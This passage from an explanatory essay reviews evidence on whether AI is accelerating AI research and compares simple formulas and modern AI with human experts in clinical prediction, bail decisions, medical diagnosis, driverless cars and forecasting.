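Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous while the rest could not speed up, the whole would run at most ten times faster. Such bottlenecks limit the loop, but AI research at ten times its present pace would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which would alarm most of the people who signed the statements of 2025 and 2026.

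Thorstad's objection about measurement has held up less well. He observed that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in things like chess ratings. Transistor counts rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is now a candidate. In 2023 the best systems could manage AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and by 2026 they could manage ones that take hours or days. Still, longer tasks don't imply proportionally greater intelligence, since nobody thinks a worker trusted with week-long projects is five times as intelligent as one given a day's work at a time.

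Together, the objections count strongly against machines becoming, within a few months, as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, but much less against a short burst of progress. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Tom Davidson, who argues that an explosion is possible, also expects it to be limited. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he guesses that there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

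### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

AI companies have handed a lot of their work to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

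Counting code is a poor way to measure research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued that if a line of code is still as valuable as before, this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

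The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and models that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For Anthropic's models, that number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that a true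 figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

The index covers "well-specified" tasks, whose answers are easy to check. METR warned that it may exaggerate the real improvement for that reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. But METR thought its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

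METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up its training runs faster, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present speed-up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half. Tadepalli, an economist, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments, and that those chips account for part of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

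Anthropic's employees report a much larger change than METR measured. In informal polls, they estimated that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows step by step that a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

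An AI's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Software progress needs labour and experiments. If these count equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the labour increase needed to about ten times.

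Her calculation supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, since ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress. Cotra is still alarmed because, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up feeds on itself. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, not just to double once. As in the growth example, one year of faster progress is not enough to tell which is happening. METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident.

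Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its share-sale filing at the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

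Cotra thought the observed figures were already enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company selling shares may want to appear to be progressing quickly, but it has little to gain from declaring that it has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's admission therefore deserves some weight as evidence of what its managers expect, but very little as a measurement.

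Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

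The gap may reflect a real difference between the two companies or a difference between their indexes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation. The accounts agree that people still run the research. METR learned at Anthropic that AI speeds up the work mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers there saw signs that it soon might. The loop Good described has begun, but people are still part of it, and nobody has shown that it is running away.

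### Old forecasts and new ones

Forecasts have been both too early and too late. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left, and his forecast looks more plausible now than it did for most of that period. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. The 2029 date is well within the range of current opinion, while people who now expect an intelligence explosion would consider 2045 late.

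AI researchers used to be more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. Thorstad cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which the typical leading researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of a 50 percent chance within 40 years. The answers shifted with the wording of the question, so the exact years are unreliable.

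Still, specific predictions from 2016 were too slow. The same researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT was producing passable ones at the end of 2022. When Grace's group asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median date for AI that beats people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before.

People close to the subject have also been surprised recently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz finds it odd that METR's result surprised anyone, since the companies had been predicting it so openly.

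Current forecasts concern different events. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is for an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

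These dates come from extending trends that are a few years old at most, and Todd's depends on one company's records. Extending Google DeepMind's steady index instead would give later dates. Even full automation would not make an intelligence explosion certain, because Davidson's odds of 60 and 20 percent already assume that AI is doing all the research.

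## Why have simple formulas matched or beaten experts since the 1950s?

A machine can forecast some things better than experts without anything like general intelligence. While Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were predicting superhuman minds, psychologists were collecting cases in which a sum simple enough to do on paper was more accurate than trained professionals.

### Clinical and mechanical prediction

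In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book reviewing about 20 studies that compared two ways of making forecasts about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts about a person, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into a fixed equation. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, predicting outcomes such as violence or success in education. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the equations were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only some of the information the experts had.

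Meehl's result has held up in later research. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. On average, its forecasts were about 10 percent more accurate. Some of its largest advantages were in predicting suicide attempts, throat infections, college grades and how soon people would leave a job.

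Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had already summed up the evidence by calling the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. That description fits 128 of the 136 studies, but it makes the experts sound worse than they were, since they tied in nearly half. A tie still favors the equation in a hospital, because an equation costs far less than a psychologist's time. The meta-analysis also left out subjects such as weather and horse racing, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general. The equations were often wrong too, though less often than the experts.

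### Why a consistent rule does better

Much of the advantage comes from consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but people who see the same facts on two occasions often reach different conclusions. In a paper on criminal justice, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors write that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, a kind of variation that behavioural scientists call "noise".

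In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test with 11 scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. The 861 patients already had independent diagnoses. For each clinician, Goldberg built an equation from the weights that the clinician seemed to give to the 11 scores. In 26 of the 29 cases, the equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Its advantage was that it applied the clinician's own weights consistently, without lapses or changes of mind.

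Random error, or noise, makes judgments less accurate. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. If someone's ratings consist of a sensible weighted sum plus random error, and the error makes up half of their variance (a standard measure of spread), the ratings will correlate with the true outcome only √0.5, or about 0.71, times as strongly as the sum alone would. A sum with a correlation of 0.50 would thus yield ratings with a correlation of about 0.35. When 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while equations that imitated the students averaged 0.50.

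### Equal weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and asked whether the weights had to be any good. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared people's forecasts with several kinds of weighted sum. One kind imitated the person's judgments, as Goldberg's equations did. Another used random weights with only the direction fixed, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. A third gave every fact the same weight. The last used regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights, and they tested it on cases they had not used to fit it.

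| Forecast | People | Sum imitating the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, forecast at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, forecast at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

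All the figures are correlations with actual outcomes. Even random weights predicted better than the people did in all four rows, and equal weights predicted better than regression in three.

Dawes illustrates equal weighting with two graduate school applicants. One has an entrance-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. If we added the raw numbers, the test score would swamp the grades, so the two measures first need a common scale. Dawes puts the range among serious applicants at 500 to 800 for the test and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades. As a rough method, we can score each applicant from 0 to 1 by how far up each range they are. The first applicant gets 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, a total of 1.13. The second gets 0.60 and 0.70, a total of 1.30, and is the better choice.

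Someone who thought the test mattered twice as much as grades would prefer the first applicant, by 1.97 to 1.90. Weights can therefore decide close cases, but they make much less difference to the ranking of a large group. If two measures are unrelated and on the same scale, their simple sum correlates 0.95 with a sum that counts one of them double. Regression can find slightly better weights, but with few cases it also fits chance patterns in the data. Dawes reports that regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the equation before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases.

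Some of this evidence is thin. The correlation of 0.19 between the admissions committee's forecasts and later ratings comes from only 23 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The evidence on forecasting grades is stronger, since none of the 80 Illinois students did better than the equal-weight sum. Loan officers came closer to matching a formula in a study by Robert Libby. The 43 officers tried to pick which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74 percent correctly. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly.

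### The broken-leg case

Meehl himself raised the objection that a formula uses only the facts someone has put into it. If an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the equation. Psychologists use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

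Researchers agree that experts should sometimes overrule a formula, but disagree about how often experts recognise those cases correctly. Suppose a formula that answers yes or no is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 10. An expert who picked those 10 at random would on average correct 2 mistakes and create 8, so the score would fall from 80 to 74. Overruling the formula raises the score only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. A broken leg is easily strong enough evidence to meet that condition, but a bad feeling about an applicant may not be.

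Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, formalize Meehl's example. Their broken-leg condition requires only a probability above zero that the person is right and the machine wrong, both when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. Almost any competent expert would meet this condition, but it doesn't require the expert to know in which cases the machine is wrong, so it cannot by itself justify letting the expert overrule the machine.

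Experts may overestimate how often they see broken-leg exceptions because the formula's mistakes are so visible. Dawes tells of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's published formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of anyone who had done better. He also thought that making exceptions could be unfair. A college that admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

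### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long studied people whose intuition worked, expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

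Klein's examples meet both conditions. Fire commanders, who have watched many fires, can often tell when a building is about to collapse. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first they could not say how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers found clues that were not yet in the medical literature, some of them the opposite of the signs in adults.

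Kahneman's early experience met neither condition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, yet he kept feeling that he had insight. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn against treating an expert's confidence as a guide to accuracy. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and seemed to confirm his predictions.

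Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas outperform people in two settings. In one, the clues are weak, so people miss them or use them inconsistently. In the other, the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, and people fail only through lapses of attention. Automatic trains at airports are an example of the second. Between these extremes, an experienced person can be very good.

This also limits how far Meehl's findings apply to other experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges among the experts who tend to do poorly. Many of the experts whom researchers have compared with formulas come from these professions. Simple formulas would have had more trouble matching firefighters or chess masters.

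### Bail in New York

Court judges were on Shanteau's list, and bail decisions provide the most thorough modern test of one of their forecasts. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. In New York City, that decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand of the city's cases. It estimated each defendant's risk of not returning from facts such as age, current charge and past record.

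Comparing the program with the judges is hard because we can see whether a defendant missed a court date only if a judge released them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. If the program would have freed a man whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have returned to court. He may resemble released defendants on paper, but the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out.

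Kleinberg's team relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented figures, that two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The program takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it rates riskiest. If 7 of those 10 were among the 18, then 11 of the remaining 80 miss court, compared with 14 of the 80 the strict judge released. Because the program chooses only among people who were released, the researchers know whether each of them came to court.

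Their best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the program ranked all defendants. It could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though violent and other offences also fell. The program could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. But the simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if free, and it assumed that judges would follow the program exactly, so the figures show what is possible rather than what would happen if a court bought the software.

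Selective labels can also make the program worse, because it learns from the same incomplete records. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that programs trained on New York bail data can discriminate between groups of defendants who would behave the same way. Correcting for the missing outcomes made the programs fairer and more accurate.

Judges also get poor feedback by Kahneman and Klein's standard. A judge may read in the newspaper about someone dangerous they released, but never finds out that someone they jailed was harmless. This may be one reason judges' errors persist despite long experience. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, add that the task is intrinsically hard because people in general are bad at reasoning with probabilities.

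Later work supports a similar but narrower conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may also predict poorly. The estimate comes from the same city as Kleinberg's study, so it does not show that judges elsewhere make the same mistakes.

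In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested the broken-leg argument by studying judges who could overrule a program's advice on bail. They compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did not count as a mistake. When judges overruled the program, 90 percent did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. These judges evidently learned little in the courtroom that was useful and that the program lacked, or they misread what they learned. The other 10 percent did not do worse than the program, so some judges may be able to recognise important facts that it misses. *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), notes that these tools have made the limits of human judgment clearer but have also raised serious concerns about their own reliability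 and accountability.

### Who chose the goal and the facts?

In all these contests, people did much of the work before the formula made a forecast. Dawes emphasised that experts choose which facts matter and know whether more of each is good or bad, while the formula only adds them up. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, in which expert doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the features the doctors had recorded did. Newer AI systems can find useful patterns in raw images and text, so they depend less on experts for this work.

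People also chose the goal. Kleinberg's program predicted only missed court dates, but a judge may care more about violent crime or about treating racial groups equally. Someone still has to supply the "judgment" that Agrawal and colleagues distinguish from prediction, because a better forecast of the wrong outcome can make a decision worse.

Dawes gives an example from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted new handgun bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the bullets would cause terrible wounds, and both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. They answered that it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three criteria. The policymakers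 could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest total stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The arithmetic took no skill, and the useful steps were getting the politicians to say what they wanted and keeping the ballistics experts to questions about bullets.

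Formulas also need upkeep. Kahneman and Klein say a good one requires the right facts, an outcome that can be measured reliably, plenty of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Bail meets the last requirement only until the law changes. If a new law stopped judges from jailing people for minor offences, a program trained on older cases would keep producing risk scores, and someone would have to notice that the scores no longer fitted the people in court.

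## Which decisions do today's AI systems make better than people?

The formulas that outperformed clinicians and judges each used a short list of already recorded facts to answer one question. Today's AI systems gather many of the facts themselves, for example by ordering tests, monitoring the road or reading foreign election results, so researchers can compare them with people on more of each decision. In 2026, AI did as well as people or better in most of the prominent comparisons in medicine, driving and forecasting. But each comparison covers less of the job than its headline suggests, and some important kinds of decisions still have no fair test.

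### Diagnosis

In the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft reported the widest gap between AI and human performance. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. To compare it with real doctors, Microsoft turned written case records into step-by-step investigations. The doctor or the AI reads a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and names a disease. A second AI program, the "gatekeeper", holds the full record and releases findings only on request, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* explains.

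Microsoft used two sets of cases. The first contained 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually hard cases as puzzles for its readers. MAI-DxO named the right disease in 83.2 percent of them and the doctors in 36.1 percent. The second contained 325 more ordinary cases of patients whom a hospital had admitted from its emergency department. MAI-DxO was right in 80.3 percent of these and the doctors in 46.8 percent. The tests that MAI-DxO chose would have cost a third to a half as much as those the doctors chose.

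The doctors were generalists who worked alone, and their scores depended heavily on what they could look up. They solved 36 percent of the hard cases with reference works and 22 percent without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the doctors in a 2025 version of the test could not use search engines or ask colleagues. They averaged 20 percent.

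The newer test is fairer in that respect. But specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. The 47-point gap is therefore good evidence that AI beats a lone generalist at diagnosing rare diseases, but weak evidence about how it compares with the specialists and teams who normally diagnose them.

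Most of the skill came from the underlying model. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved 78.9 percent of the hard cases with only a short prompt, at an estimated cost of $8,400 a case. The simulated panel added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Anyone with access to a leading model therefore has most of this diagnostic ability.

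The journal prints the answers to its puzzles, so a model may have read some of them in training. Memorization is less likely to explain the results on the emergency cases, because researchers have to apply for access to those records.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes other weaknesses in the emergency cases. They include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and leave out those who went straight to intensive care. A real emergency doctor also has to recognise people who have nothing seriously wrong with them. When the record does not answer a question, the gatekeeper can make up an answer, so some of the findings do not come from a real patient. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records changed the official diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18 percent. If the other records are wrong about as often, even a perfect diagnostician would score well below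 100.

The scoring also treats all mistakes alike, so missing a curable infection counts the same as missing an untreatable disease. A test of diagnosis alone does not measure the judgment that determined the liver patient's choice.

In April, *Science* published a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues in Boston that tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model, on the records of real emergency patients. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model's diagnosis was exactly right or very close in 67 percent of 76 cases, while two senior doctors managed 55 and 50 percent. With so few patients, luck could explain part of the lead. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

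The model worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model probably would not have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026).

Google went further and tested a system called AMIE at a Boston clinic, where 98 patients described their symptoms to it in writing before their appointments while a doctor watched every conversation. AMIE's first suggestion matched the clinic's eventual diagnosis in 56 percent of cases, and one of its first seven matched in 90 percent, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). Because these figures measure agreement with the clinic, AMIE could not have scored higher than the clinic's doctors, even if it was sometimes right when they were wrong.

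Evaluators who did not know who had written each treatment plan found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had neither the patients' full records nor a physical examination. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reported that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety, but they flagged one invented statement and stepped in to clarify medical points in five cases. The trial took place in 2025, so its results also understate what newer models can do.

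AI is now better than generalist doctors at diagnosing diseases from written records. It is not known whether patients would be healthier if AI made the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at the Boston hospital where Rodman works, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors' decisions.

### Driving

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, regularly compares its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American city areas with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The difference was even larger at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15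 injury crashes with other vehicles and people would have had an estimated 404 over the same distance.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but they also have support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body that American insurers fund. Comparing crashes per mile isn't enough for a fair comparison, because people and companies report crashes differently. The institute estimates that half of all crashes involving human drivers, and a third of those that cause injuries, are never reported to police. But driverless-car companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park.

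ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a study of 736 incidents reported from 2021 to 2024. Researchers judged that only 22 percent would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. On this basis, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

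The overall advantage varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than people's, but the sample there was small. The institute's injury figure is probably about right, because it is almost the same as Waymo's own even though the researchers used a different method and an earlier period. Only Waymo gave the researchers its mileage, so they could not calculate a rate for its competitors. The evidence therefore supports an advantage for Waymo's cars, not for driverless cars in general.

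Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Critics say the gap in accidents may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. A city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably compare Waymo with the drivers it has, but these figures don't show whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in an equally good car.

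Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving, so at that rate we would expect only three or four over Waymo's entire distance. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, but serious injuries must make up most of that category.

In November 2026 the same cars mishandled situations that most drivers find easy. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco, where a construction crew was working. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series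 Of Incidents*.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June, it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It filed two more safety recalls days after the ban, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate, even though it could have killed a worker. The regulator acted on that danger, while Waymo's comparison includes only harm that has already happened.

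Three cars also made the same mistake in the same place. When one person misreads a closure, the next driver often reads it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to fail on the same cases (high error correlation). A fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate and still risk many failures at once. Waymo has continued its driverless rides on city streets, where most of the evidence in its favour comes from.

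### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate the probability of events such as an American state restricting new data centres before September. Researchers often score these estimates with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the data-centre question and the true chance is 70 percent.

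| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The accurate forecaster has the best average score, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating or by hiding doubt. But the overconfident forecaster scores best on this question 70 percent of the time. The averages differ so little that it takes many questions to tell who is better.

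AI caught up with the best people on such questions during 2026. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead, but projected that AI could overtake its wider community of users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

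Parity here means that the institute could not statistically distinguish the AI's scores from those of skilled people. The two may be equally good, or there may still be too few questions to separate them. Tournament results are weaker evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares them to exhibition matches because they are not strict contests between matched opponents. This comparison deserves some weight because the writer works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, and would benefit from a bolder claim.

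Still, forecasting tournaments avoid two of the problems with medical tests. No competitor can have seen the answers, because they do not exist yet, and the organisers do not make the competing AI systems.

Much of the AI's advantage comes from the amount of work it does. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take an experienced forecaster a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels for another. The best systems also combine language models from several companies. These models investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer.

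Developers can also give a forecasting system only the information available before a past event, check its forecast, change its instructions and try again. This gives the system the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need. A person has to wait months to find out whether a forecast was right, while an AI system can practise on thousands of past questions. The practice is useful only if the underlying model has not already read about the outcomes.

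AI forecasting has improved quickly, but it has lagged on the conditional forecasts that people need to make decisions. A government deciding whether to require a vaccine, for example, needs to forecast what would happen with the rule and what would happen without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which reports conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute had found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at these forecasts than at ordinary questions. Experts there thought in November that it was still behind the top superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They are working on a new test.

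Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough to make a good decision. Voters tend to remove a government when the economy is weakening, so a forecaster could correctly predict a recession if the opposition wins, even though the opposition's victory would not cause it. Someone who voted against the opposition to avoid the recession would be making a mistake. To choose well, we need to know what our choice would change, and a record of predicting ordinary events is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can tell us that.

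### Running a business or a long project

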